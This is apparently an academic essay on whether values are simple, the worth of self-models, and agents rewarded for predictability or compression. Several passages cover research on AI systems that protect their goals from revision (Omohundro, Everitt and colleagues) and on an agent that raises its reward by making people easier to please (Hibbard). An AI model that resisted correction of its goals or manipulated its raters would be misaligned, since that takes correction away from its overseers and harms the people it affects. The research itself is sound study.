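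Wei Dai replied that having complex motives does not show that a person's real values are complex. He understood real values as those someone would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting their principles and judgements until they agree. Much of what looks like valuing might then turn out to be mere behaviour. Nobody thinks that the random swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, or exactly how easily someone becomes addicted to gambling, expresses their values. He was not sure that he would keep even boredom, which Yudkowsky lists among the things worth preserving. He traced his dislike of a future in which people could enjoy the same thing for ever to an aversion to things that look too easy. He suspected that this aversion came from a wish to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he did not want to base his preferences on that.

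The participant cousin_it pointed out that the result would depend heavily on where a person started. Someone who distrusts simplification would begin by protecting his values against it, while someone like Wei Dai would begin by weakening that protection, and the two could end up with very different values. Wei Dai agreed that people could diverge like this. If so, his argument shows only that some people's endorsed values may be simple, and it gives no guidance to a person who has thought about her exceptions and still holds them.

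Another participant tried to shift the burden of proof by arguing that very few of the values an agent could have are simple, and that human brains contain an enormous amount of accidental detail. On this view, it would be as surprising for human values to have a short summary as for the air in a room to collect in one corner. The counting is correct, since fewer than one in 2^900 of the value systems that take 1,000 bits to list has a description shorter than 100 bits. But this treats all 1,000-bit lists as equally likely, whereas the Solomonoff prior would give most of the weight to those with short descriptions. Equal weighting seems more suitable for the motives that evolution left behind. Wei Dai asked what remains after reflection, and reflection may favour some value systems over others, so counting the possibilities does not answer the question.

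The best answer in the discussion was that supposedly simple theories are not very simple. A utilitarian has to decide whether two identical copies of a happy person count twice, and whether a machine is better off if it stores a larger number in its pleasure register. She also has to choose between total and average welfare and find a way to compare infinite worlds. Each choice can lead to very different preferences, and the participant who made this point thought that utilitarians had made little progress towards a precise theory in 60 years. Wei Dai observed that this makes all values complex but does not show that human values are much more complex than a plain desire for pleasure. He also suggested that someone with no intuition about one of these choices might simply be indifferent. The answer still weakens the case for replacement, since Ruth's principle took 20 bits only because "better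 off on the whole" left nearly all of these questions open.

The same participant expected some complexity to survive reflection because holding a value often gives a person reason to keep it, as is true of many values. A person who wants varied experiences, for example, does not want to become content without them. Someone objected that beliefs can also lead people to keep them, and that this is no reason to hold them. However, we can criticise persistent beliefs for being false. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is a similar standard of truth for values.

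A later commenter distinguished between what people approve of and what they like. He thought reflection might simplify what people approve of, but doubted that it could ever simplify what they like, and thought that a life without things they like would be dull. On this view, reflection mostly ranks values, and a low-ranked value still counts whenever nothing more important conflicts with it. Ruth could decide that helping people matters more than keeping a promise to the dead, and still keep the promise when nobody needs her help.

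### Values that follow from other values

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. His evidence is that people predict one another's values in cases they have never observed. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten his health. In de Font-Reaulx's model, the value of an outcome o is

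V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome x. Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −10 and staying well a value of 0, and believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The expected value is −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her even if she does not care about it for its own sake.

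Anyone who knows Miriam's beliefs can therefore leave vaccination off the list of her values and infer it when needed. This could make the list much shorter without changing her values, but it does not shorten the part that gives r(o). De Font-Reaulx mentions fast cars, free speech, the survival of the tiger and goals by Liverpool as things people value, but his argument does not show how many of these they value for their own sake. He also treats values as facts about a person's psychology, so he is not arguing that anyone should have fewer of them.

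His model does provide one good reason to give up a value. If Miriam learns that she is immune to flu, she can stop valuing the vaccine without changing what she ultimately wants. An exception to Ruth's principle might also rest on a false belief. Perhaps she refuses to read the diary only because she wrongly thinks her sister would find out. Once she knew better, she could discard that judgement because the belief was false, even if the correction made her values longer to describe. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should give people what they now want or what they would want with more accurate beliefs.

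Forum writers still argue about Yudkowsky's thesis. One claimed that value is not very complex and that Yudkowsky had taken people's apparent values too much at face value, while another defended him with the evolutionary explanation. A recent version of the dispute is about whether human values are low-dimensional, meaning that a few quantities determine how much a person values any outcome. Even low-dimensional values may have no short description. Suppose that whether Ruth likes a journey depends only on its length in seconds, from 1 to 1,000, but follows no pattern, so that she likes 412 and dislikes 413. Her values have one dimension but take about 1,000 bits to describe. Conversely, the values of someone who wants to maximize humanity's total welfare depend on billions of quantities, one for each person, but a single sentence describes them.

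## What an agent gains by modelling itself

An agent can want an accurate model of itself without any change to its values, because the model helps it make decisions. A self-model has instrumental value if the agent gets more of what it wants with the model than without it. Some philosophers think that agents also want to understand themselves as an end in itself, but a self-model can be worth the resources it takes even for an agent with no such wish. Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information, which is what the agent expects to get if it can consult the information before choosing, minus what it expects to get if it chooses without it.

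### A membership that might go unused

A yearly membership at the swimming pool next to Ruth's office costs 300. It is worth 500 to her if she uses it and nothing if she doesn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. Without a self-model, she expects to lose 50 by buying, so she declines and gets 0.

Suppose she can consult a self-model that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever she is going to do. Half the time it predicts that she will use the pool. She then buys, and expects 0.8 × 500 − 300 = 100. The other half of the time it predicts that she won't, and she declines. On average she gets 50, so the model is worth 50 to her. For a model with accuracy a, the value is

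½ · (500a − 300) = 250a − 150,

which comes to 75 for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and 100 for a perfect one. The value reaches zero at an accuracy of 60 per cent. A model less accurate than that is useless here, because Ruth would lose money on average by buying even after a favourable prediction.

Self-models also take time and effort to build and run. If this takes 5 off the value of the 80 per cent model and 40 off the value of the 90 per cent model, Ruth ends up with 45 from the first and 35 from the second, so she should choose the first. When the first is also the shorter model, as it often will be, she has a reason to prefer brevity, but only because the shorter model takes less time and effort. She knows that the longer one is right more often, and she would choose it if both took the same time and effort. Her choice is therefore no evidence that the shorter account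 is true, and it gives her no reason to behave more as that account predicts.

The result can change even if nothing about Ruth does. If she has to decide on two such memberships and can use the same model for both with no further deduction, the 80 per cent model brings her 95 and the 90 per cent model 110. MDL does not take these stakes into account. It favours Ruth's 120-bit rule over her 40-bit rule, but if she loses one point for each bit she has to learn and apply, the longer rule is worth having only if each of the 20 mistakes it prevents would lose her more than 4 points. The 40-bit rule might be better for someone who uses the forecast to choose her shoes, but perhaps not for someone who uses it to book an expensive parking space.

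An agent that already has a fair idea of its habits gains less from modelling itself. If Ruth thinks it 90 per cent likely that she will use the pool, she buys without consulting any model and expects to gain 150. A perfect model would save her 300 in one case out of ten, so it is worth 30. The 80 per cent model is worth nothing, because even when it predicts that she won't use the pool, there is a 69 per cent chance that she will, and buying pays whenever the chance is above 60 per cent.

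### Making goals explicit

Steve Omohundro writes in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to model themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. He calls such tendencies "drives", and explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that he means instrumental subgoals that appear in a wide variety of systems. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that they are actions rather than drives or goals. Hibbard's wording suits self-modelling, because a machine that studies itself to play better chess need not want self-knowledge.

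In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that a system that can change its own software has a lot to gain, since a better algorithm improves everything it does afterwards. But a change that subtly alters its goals also affects everything it does afterwards, and the results could be very bad by its present standards. The system will therefore want to understand itself in detail before it changes anything.

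The value of this understanding can be calculated in the same way as for the membership. Imagine a chess robot that expects to play 10,000 games and win half of them. An upgrade would raise its share of wins to 55 per cent, but has a one in ten chance of also altering its goals so that it stops playing. Without a self-model, the robot expects 4,950 wins if it upgrades and 5,000 if it doesn't, so it doesn't upgrade. With a self-model that always detected the fault, it would upgrade only when this was safe, and would expect 5,450 wins. The model is therefore worth building if the effort it takes would lose the robot fewer than 450 wins. Omohundro's argument thus supports detailed self-models where the stakes are high, and gives no reason to prefer short ones.

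The argument about goals is similar. Designers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, but later versions of the system will make their own changes and are unlikely to preserve implicit goals. The system therefore has a reason to state its goals explicitly. If it has several, such as playing both chess and draughts, it also has to decide how to weigh them against each other. Omohundro expects it to settle on a utility function, because an agent without consistent preferences can waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. A system that examines its own design can look for all its weaknesses, if the search doesn't use too many resources, whereas competition and natural selection remove only those that rivals are currently exploiting.

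*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a forum post that quotes Omohundro on this point, questions whether a system whose goals are only implicit would be motivated to work them out. A system that already predicts the results of possible changes and compares them by how well they serve some objective has a motive to protect that objective, but it also already partly represents it. If a system instead acts from habits that involve no such comparison, it has no motive to protect anything. Omohundro assumes a system with at least some ability to model the effects of its actions, so his argument applies best to systems between these extremes, which evaluate future outcomes but can't yet describe how.

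Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalise the argument about preserving goals in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates them with its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have by then could do well by switching to an easier goal.

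A system that states its goals may also state them wrongly, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, its behaviour is compatible with many reward functions. If it then protects the reward function it has stated from revision, the mistake may last. A bad forecast about the pool costs Ruth at most 300, but if she wrote down that an act is right when it leaves people better off on the whole, and made that rule impossible to revise, she would permanently lose all her exceptions to it.

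Omohundro does say that a system might shorten its goals if its utility function takes up a lot of storage. It might delete the parts it doesn't expect to use, though he thinks this is unlikely to matter. Whether it should delete a part depends on how likely that part is to be useful. Suppose Ruth loses 1 point a year by remembering that she prefers the canal. She should keep the preference if it has a 10 per cent chance of improving a day off by 20 points, but not if the chance is 3 per cent.

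### An agent that learns what its actions are worth

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard considers an agent that can buy more computing power. To decide whether to buy it, the agent would like to know what it would do with the extra power, but with its current power it can't simulate a faster version of itself in time. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead learn from experience how well things go after each kind of action.

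Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, sets out the definitions in more detail. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation. A utility function u gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later scores. As its model of the environment, the agent adopts the program q that maximises

P(h | q) · 2^(−length(q)),

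where P(h | q) is the probability that q assigns to the observations in the history h, given the agent's actions. This is the two-part code again, with the bits turned into probabilities. Hibbard allows only programs with limited memory and loops that repeat a preset number of times, so an agent with enough time could find the best one.

An agent that plans as AIXI does would use this program to look ahead. Hibbard's agent looks back. For each past action i, it adds up the discounted scores from that step to the present step t:

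value(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γ·u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i)·u(hₜ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

The sum stops at the present, and the division scales it up to estimate what it would be if it continued forever. The agent adds these values to its record as though they were observations, and searches again for the program that best explains the record. This program has to account for the agent's own values as well as the world, so it includes a self-model. The agent uses the program to predict the value that would follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

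In correspondence that Hibbard (2015) quotes, Benja Fallenstein illustrates the idea with an agent whose average score rises whenever it upgrades its hardware. With γ at 0.9, an agent that scores 0.5 at every step has a value of 5. If its scores rise to 0.6 after one upgrade and 0.7 after another, its value rises to 6 and then 7. A short program that models this history might contain the rule that every upgrade adds 1, and the agent would then expect a value of 8 after a third. It can decide to buy the upgrade without knowing how it will use the new hardware. Fallenstein's point is that a model can capture a relationship like this one even if it is much too small to simulate the world or the agent in it.

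Unlike Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions, Hibbard's agent predicts only how well it will do. It looks only one action ahead, so it assumes nothing about its later form and can evaluate changes that would completely replace its program.

Hibbard expects this agent to find explanations that cover both its own improvements and those of the agents around it, because shorter programs get more weight. If it has watched other chess programs play better after they began to search more moves ahead, one rule can cover both those programs and itself, so it can estimate the value of its own first upgrade before making it. Hibbard cites Ferreira, who found an approximate relationship between a chess program's rating and how far ahead it searches. Designers can use this relationship to predict the strength of a program they have not yet built.

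The same preference for short programs could lead the agent to extend a pattern too far. If upgrades bring diminishing returns, the third might raise its value only to 7.2. The pattern might also be a coincidence, for example if each upgrade happened just as the agent began to face weaker opponents. More data would reveal either mistake, but an agent deciding whether to make a large, irreversible change to itself may have no similar cases to learn from.

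Hibbard thinks designers should define the utility function in terms of what the agent has learned about the world, but this also risks circularity. The past values would depend on the utility function, the utility function on the learned model, and the model on the past values. He avoids this by calculating utility with the model from an earlier step.

An accurate model of what raises the agent's values can lead it to harm others. If its utility depends on how highly people rate events, the agent may learn to raise its values by making people easier to please. Hibbard proposes comparing how people would have rated the same events before and after the agent acted. If they would have given a value of 5 before the action but give 8 after it, the difference is due to the change in the people, and the agent records the action's value as 0. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that this would always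 prevent such actions, because it depends on how well the learned model generalises from past cases to future ones. He suggests that designers might instead estimate the probability that it will work.

### Rules for one's later self

People often need to predict themselves because they expect to make choices that they disapprove of now. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, attributes this to the way people discount the future. In his account, a reward of size A that will arrive after a delay D is worth

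A / (1 + kD)

now, where k measures impatience. Suppose Ruth can go straight home on Monday evenings, which is worth 4 points to her at once, or have a swim, which is worth 10 points two days later. Let k be 1 per day. On the Friday before, going home is worth 1 point and swimming about 1.7, so she plans to swim. On Monday evening they are worth 4 and 3.3, and she goes home. If each day of delay reduced the value of a reward by the same proportion, her preference would never reverse in this way.

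Ainslie thinks people overcome such temptations with personal rules, such as "swim every Monday". If Ruth believes that she will repeat tonight's choice on the next two Mondays, she is choosing between two series of rewards. As she values them tonight, going home three times is worth about 4.8 points and swimming three times about 4.9, so she swims.

The rule works through Ruth's self-model, because her reason to swim tonight is the effect on what she can expect of herself later. If tonight's choice affects only the next two Mondays, it has to change her chance of swimming on each of them by about 81 percentage points to give her enough reason to swim. If it affects the next nine, about 37 points are enough. Her position resembles that of an agent that cooperates with its copy, but a causal decision theorist can accept her reasoning more easily, because next Monday she will remember what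 she did tonight, and the memory can affect what she does.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a similar account in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where he argued that a principle ties the decision about one act to the whole class of acts it covers. Ruth prefers going home only for a short time on Monday evening, and prefers the swim both before and after. On Nozick's view, the longer duration of her preference for the swim is a reason to side with it. He also thought that an act can come to symbolise the others in its class, so that breaking a principle once has some of the badness of breaking it every time. People who can rely on themselves to keep their principles can begin long projects, and other people can rely on them too.

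Such rules have to be simple because the person who interprets them is also the one who wants to break them. If Ruth's rule has many exceptions, she can usually find one that lets her go home tonight. She then can't infer from going home whether she will keep the rule in future, so she loses her reason to swim. This argument for simplicity doesn't depend on how much storage a rule needs or whether simpler rules are more likely to be true. Ainslie therefore stresses bright lines, and thinks it can be easier to give up alcohol altogether than to drink in moderation. Ruth's 120-bit rule, with its clauses about early meetings and dark weeks, predicts her journeys better than the 40-bit rule, but it would give her more excuses if she used it as a resolution.

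Nozick argued that a finely adjusted principle may fit someone's aims better than a coarse one, but if it is too complicated, others can't see that she is following it. He also warned against principles that one will be strongly tempted to break, since each failure makes one less able to rely on oneself. It may be better to skip most desserts each week than to try to skip them all. However, someone who could have dessert every night can eat it on the first three nights without breaking the gentler rule, so the rule offers little help at the start of the week.

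Nozick also defended taking money already spent into account when making decisions, which economists regard as a mistake. Steele (1996), in a reply to him, states the usual doctrine that only avoidable costs, which necessarily lie in the future, should count. Nozick observed that people who do count past spending can use this to their advantage, for example by buying theatre tickets in advance because they know they won't want to waste them. If paying for the membership would raise Ruth's chance of using the pool from 50 to 70 per cent, buying it is worth 50 to her. Knowing this one fact about herself is worth as much as having the 80 per cent model. A defender of the usual doctrine can reply that the price still gives her no reason to swim on a particular evening, and that she is exploiting a bias she would be better off without if her rules were strong enough.

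### Learning about oneself along with the world

An agent may not need a special method to get these benefits. *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post by a writer called Daniel, argues that a computable agent can learn a model of itself along with everything else. Its example is a system that learns which reward and next state of the world follow from each state and action, then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. One action brings a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

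Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, an ordinary action earns 1 point each time, and a tempting action earns 4 points but freezes the system. The system may expect 40 points from taking the tempting action at every step. It takes the action, gets 4 points, and earns nothing more. Further experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the system's model treats its own actions as free choices. It learns what the tempting action does to the world and what doing nothing does, but not that taking the tempting action leads to its doing nothing afterwards.

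Daniel's solution is to add a second model that predicts the next state from the present state alone. This model has to allow for what the system usually does, so it contains an implicit self-model. To evaluate an action, the system uses the first model for one step and the second for the steps after that. It can then learn to save the tempting action for the last step, for a total of 13 points. (This works only if the system can tell from the state that it is frozen. If the two kinds of state look the same, the second model can't predict them differently.)

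Jessica, who replied to the post, doubted that this was enough. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for up to t steps needs about 2^l · t steps. A hypothesis about the agent therefore has to predict a computation about 2^l times as long as its own, which is about a million times as long even when l is only 20. Reflective oracles avoid the difficulty in theory, but she pointed out that they do not explain how an agent with limited resources could reason about a more powerful one.

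Jessica also objected that the second model leaves out the agent's program. If a fault in the code will make the agent shut down on 29 February, a model based on past behaviour won't predict it before the first leap year. An agent that could reason about its own code might find the fault in advance. Daniel accepted that precise self-models would need some way to handle uncertainty about computations the agent hasn't run, but he thought approximate ones might be good enough. They clearly are for a decision like Ruth's, since she can be right about the pool 80 per cent of the time without simulating her own brain. Jessica's objection is more serious for rare events and for major changes to the agent, where past behaviour is a poor guide.

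### Agents that gain nothing, and forecasts that do harm

Self-knowledge has no value to an agent that would make the same choices without it. An agent that has unlimited computing power and will always make the best choice can predict its later choices by working out which would be best. It could decide about the membership by calculating how many days a swim would be worthwhile, without needing a record of its past habits. The gains that Omohundro, Hibbard and Ainslie describe all depend on some limitation, such as a lack of computing power or a tendency to give in to temptation. An agent without these limitations might still learn about the world by observing itself, as in the case of Ruth and her twin.

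A self-model can leave an agent worse off. Ruth's underestimated how often she would cycle, so she turned down a locker that would have paid for itself. Free information can't lower an agent's expected result if the agent knows how reliable it is and can ignore it, but people often misjudge how well they know themselves. Suppose Ruth treats a self-model as right 80 per cent of the time when it is right only 55 per cent of the time. She buys the membership whenever the model predicts that she will use the pool, and loses 25 on average each time she buys, or 12.5 each time she consults the model. She would have done better to decline without consulting it.

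Other agents may also see the forecast. After a favourable prediction from the 80 per cent model, Ruth would pay up to 400 for the membership. A pool that could see the prediction could charge her that much, leaving her with no gain to offset the cost of the model. In a contest, an opponent who can predict an agent's moves can prepare for them. Hibbard proposes that a self-modelling agent should learn when to choose its actions at random. But being predictable sometimes helps an agent. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would harm the agent too, and then reveals this desire to a possible attacker, who may then leave it alone.

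## Acting so as to be easy to describe

An agent whose self-model makes mistakes can correct the model or change its behaviour to fit it. If Ruth cycled on every dry morning and no others, her 40-bit rule would have no exceptions, and her log of 1,000 mornings would take 50 bits to describe instead of 208. Her description of herself would be shorter and more accurate, although she would have learned nothing new about her old habits. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that agents have a reason to change their behaviour in this way, or that they will do so if rewarded for predicting themselves.

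### Velleman on action and self-understanding

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the philosopher David Velleman argues that the central motive in all human behaviour is a desire for self-knowledge. Israel (1992) notes in a review of the book that one can get true beliefs by fitting one's beliefs to the facts or by fitting the facts to one's beliefs. On Velleman's view, people satisfy their desire for self-knowledge mainly in the second way.

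Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, illustrates the idea with a person who bursts into tears, then gets a hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. At first she cries only from grief. Afterwards she goes on crying partly because she sees that crying makes sense given her grief, and this turns mere behaviour into an action. If she couldn't think of anything to cry about, she would wonder why she was crying, and her tears would taper off. The drive towards self-understanding can only reinforce or oppose her grief, and does not itself make her cry.

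On this view, every action aims at making sense to the agent, much as every belief aims at being true. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, compares such an aim to the object of a game. People kicking a ball around a field are playing football only if they are trying to score more goals than their opponents. Similarly, people are acting only if they are trying to do what makes sense, so the standard of making sense applies to everyone who acts. A reason for doing something is then a consideration that would help the agent explain the act in terms of her motives and circumstances.

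A short description of an act is not enough to explain it. "Buying shoes I don't need" is brief and accurate, but Velleman counts it as a reason against the purchase, because it makes the purchase harder to understand. A good explanation relates the act to motives that also explain other things the agent does. Velleman uses this idea of unity to account for the axioms of decision theory, which rule out circular preferences, among other things. He argues that these axioms are norms of rationality because preferences that satisfy them can always be described in "integrative terms", which gives the agent a kind of self-knowledge. He objects to inconsistent preferences because no unified account fits them, whereas Omohundro objected that they waste resources.

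An example shows how unity relates to description length, though he doesn't measure unity in bits. Ten options form 45 pairs, so an arbitrary set of preferences between them takes 45 bits to list. If the preferences are consistent, a ranking from best to worst captures them all in about 22 bits.

One could model the drive by subtracting points from each option's score for every bit needed to state that act, given what Ruth believes about herself. Her 40-bit rule is right on 97 per cent of mornings. If she therefore assigns a probability of 0.97 to cycling on a dry morning, cycling takes 0.04 bits to state and taking the bus takes about 5. At 0.2 points per bit, the drive adds about 1 point to the case for cycling. That would determine her choice only when her other motives were closely balanced.

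The philosopher Phil Clark objected that this theory does not yield a single standard for all agents. Someone looking for his keys needs only the aim of finding them, not a general aim of finding whatever he looks for. Clark suggested that when he makes shrimp Alfredo, he likewise needs only the aim of making sense in what he does about shrimp Alfredo. Different agents would then have different aims on different occasions. Velleman replied that an agent who is still choosing between cooking and something else can't yet have an aim specific to cooking. He wants to do whichever makes more sense, which is a general aim.

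This reply shows that a choice between different acts needs a common standard, but not that the standard is intelligibility. Ruth could compare the bicycle and the bus by how dry she would stay and whether she would arrive on time, without asking which choice she would find easier to explain. Velleman also cites decades of experiments in which people came to believe things they had been induced to say, or to want things they had been induced to choose. Those results are good evidence that people seek consistency between their attitudes and their behaviour, but weaker evidence that every action has this aim or that people ought to pursue it. A miser who suddenly gives money away may puzzle himself and others, while one who becomes even meaner is easy to understand. If intelligibility were the only standard, a miser would therefore have a reason to become meaner. Velleman can answer that a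 miser who has begun to feel pity has a motive that explains the gift, but then his reason to give comes mostly from the pity.

### A compact code for the agent itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber derives self-models from data compression. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and uses part of its computing time to find shorter ways to encode it. Because the agent is involved in everything in this history, Schmidhuber expects an efficient compressor to form an internal symbol for the agent, just as a symbol for daylight is useful in a world where the sun rises every day. He proposes calling the agent self-aware whenever it actively uses this symbol.

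Suppose that it takes 500 bits to define such a symbol for Ruth, including her height, working hours and usual routes, and that using it saves 2 bits on each day's entries. After 250 days, the symbol would have saved as many bits as it took to define. This is a plausible reason to expect a self-model in any agent that compresses a long history, though Schmidhuber offers it as an informal argument, not an experimental finding. It also implies nothing about how the agent should behave, since complicated habits would only make the code for Ruth longer.

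Behaviour comes in through Schmidhuber's proposal to reward the agent for improvements in compression. In its simplest form, the reward at time t + 1 is

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h),

where h is the history up to time t + 1, p(t) is the compressor the agent had at time t, and C is the number of bits that a compressor needs for the history. Both compressors have to encode the same history, since otherwise the reward would also depend on how much new data had arrived. If Ruth replaces her 40-bit rule with her 120-bit rule, the description of her 1,000 mornings shrinks from 241 bits to 208, and she earns 33. On the next morning, if she discovers nothing new, she earns nothing. Another version of C adds the logarithm of the running time, so that saving one bit is worth as much as halving the time. If the new rule took eight times as long to apply, the reward would be 30.

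Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor would learn from them. An agent with that reward can get stuck watching random noise, which it will never learn to predict. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictor instead. He thinks people have a similar drive, and recalls grinning at himself in a mirror whenever he got better at juggling. Watching himself juggle gave him new observations with a regularity he was still learning, and the pleasure faded once he was used to it.

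### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested whether self-prediction makes a system simpler. They trained neural networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict the activations of some of their own internal units. Training minimised

L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σ(â − a)²,

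where L_c is the classification loss, a stands for the n activations, â for the network's predictions of them, and the two weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Training can change both â and a. The network can therefore reduce its loss by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict.

The researchers used two measures of complexity. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer. When many weights are close to zero, some of the layer's inputs can have almost no effect on its output. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters effectively matter. It describes the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most slightly higher. Halving the extra loss allowed shrinks this volume by a factor of roughly 2^λ, where λ is the RLCT, so specifying one of the settings takes about λ more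 bits. A low RLCT means that the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much. Before measuring either quantity, the researchers removed the outputs that made the self-predictions, so that they compared networks of identical structure.

They trained each version of a network ten times. For handwritten digits, the networks had hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, and w_s took five values from 1 to 50. They also tested a larger network on colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and a text network that judged whether film reviews were favourable. On all three tasks, self-modelling narrowed the spread of the weights and lowered the RLCT, apart from some failed runs. More emphasis on self-modelling generally lowered the RLCT further, though on the photographs it did not steadily narrow the spread of the weights. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, and rose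 slightly on the film reviews. But at a w_s of 20 or 50, the digit networks with 64 or 128 units did not learn to recognise digits properly, which made their RLCT figures meaningless.

These results support the claim that self-prediction can simplify a network's internal workings. They are weaker evidence about behaviour, because most of the digit networks classified the test images almost equally well with or without self-modelling. The self-model was also very modest. In the digit networks, the layer that predicted the hidden activations received those same activations as input, so it could have predicted them perfectly by copying them. The baseline networks had no extra task, so it remains unclear whether self-prediction simplifies a network more than other extra tasks or an ordinary penalty on large weights would. The RLCT figures are also estimates. Premakumar and colleagues chose their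 sampling settings partly by judging the shape of the loss curves, and one check on the sampling gave lower values than they had expected.

Later work has tested more demanding self-models. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) had a network disable or alter its own components, observe what happened, and learn to predict the effects of changes it had not tried. In 30 fresh runs on an artificial network, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of experiments on pairs of components rose from 4 to 56. When Tomaszewski scrambled which result belonged to which experiment, the error was more than five times as large, so the network had learned something specific about itself that it could not have learned by copying activations.

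Using the model to choose changes also reduced regret by 31.7 per cent compared with ignoring it. However, the model did not significantly outperform a policy that stored the results of direct tests, and it did not reliably identify components that work only in combination. In a larger test on photographs, it gave no advantage in robustness over searching directly for repairs with the same budget. Tomaszewski accepts the earlier finding that self-prediction simplifies networks, but his results cast doubt on the assumption that an agent with a predictive self-model will act better than one with a plain record.

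### Rewarding repetitive actions

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, applied a similar pressure directly to behaviour. They rewarded simulated bodies for sequences of movements that a compressor could shorten. They built two new versions of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that rewards an agent for performing its task and adds a bonus for acting somewhat randomly.

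One version, LZ-SAC, uses LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program that replaces a repeated stretch of data with a pointer to an earlier copy. At each step the agent receives

r − α · (log π(a | s) + extra bits),

where r is the task reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s, and the extra bits are what the action adds to the compressed file of recent actions. The constant α sets the price of complexity, and it was 0.1 for nearly all tasks.

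The other version, SPAC, has a self-model. A neural network φ learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous actions alone, and the agent receives

r − α · (log π(a | s) − log φ(a | earlier actions)).

Suppose, to simplify, that there are only a few possible actions and the policy gives the chosen one a probability of 0.9. The penalty is about 0.04 points if the self-model gave that action a probability of 0.6, and about 0.29 points if it gave 0.05. The agent therefore gains by entering states where its actions will be predictable, and by acting in ways that signal what it will do next.

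Saanum and colleagues trained the agents on eight movement tasks for a million steps each, with five runs per task. On most tasks LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and often ended with higher rewards, and at worst it matched SAC. Making SAC less random did not close the gap. When they added noise to the agents' observations, LZ-SAC still earned the highest returns at every noise level, although its returns fell to 28 per cent of their level without noise.

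SPAC did best on two tasks, swinging up a jointed pendulum and swimming like a fish. On the hopping, running and walking tasks, it earned only about 75 per cent as much reward as LZ-SAC. It had simplified its movements by holding some joints at a constant setting and switching others between two extremes. But it used less information, and it earned the most reward per bit on five of the eight tasks. LZ-SAC earned the most per bit on the other three.

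The experiments give good evidence that a preference for repetition helps an agent find repetitive solutions, such as walking and running. In another test, the agents chose their first 15 actions normally, and the researchers then generated the rest from the compressor or the self-model without further observations. Even LZ4, which had learned nothing about the tasks, did better than chance, and on two running tasks it came close to the trained self-model. A task that requires a different response to each new situation might give the opposite result. SPAC is closer than LZ-SAC to an agent that acts to fit its self-model, and on several tasks it gave up a quarter of the reward to do so. Saanum and colleagues attribute this partly to the time the self-model needs to learn. They also point out that a sophisticated enough self-model could learn to predict complex actions, making the agent predictable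 without being simple. They suggest penalizing the length of the self-model as well, which would bring the reward closer to a two-part code.

### Doing nothing for ever

If short descriptions were valuable in themselves, the ideal agent would do nothing for ever. Its policy would take only a few bits to state, and its log would compress to almost nothing. Other rewards can outweigh this preference for brevity. Suppose an ordinary morning is worth 2 points to Ruth and adds about 0.2 bits to the description of her log. She would stay in bed only if the penalty were more than 10 points per bit. But her only reason to get up is the 2 points, and the preference for brevity always counts against it. SPAC moved slightly towards inactivity when it held some joints still.

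Velleman's reply to Clark also fits this case. He argues that an act has to make sense and that the agent also needs some motive for it. A rational agent does not try to do as many intelligible things as possible, just as a rational believer does not collect as many truths as possible. Ruth wants exercise and has work to do, so she would find it hard to explain a life spent in bed. This answers the objection for anyone with ordinary motives. But if her motives faded, staying in bed would make sense too, and the aim of self-understanding would give her no reason to want them back.

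Schmidhuber answers that the agent is rewarded for getting better at compressing its history, not for having a history that is short to describe. An agent that stays in the dark soon has a completely predictable history, and one that watches random noise has a history it can never compress. Neither makes any further progress, so both should get bored. If Ruth stayed in bed for 1,000 mornings, she would be rewarded for noticing the pattern but not for continuing it.

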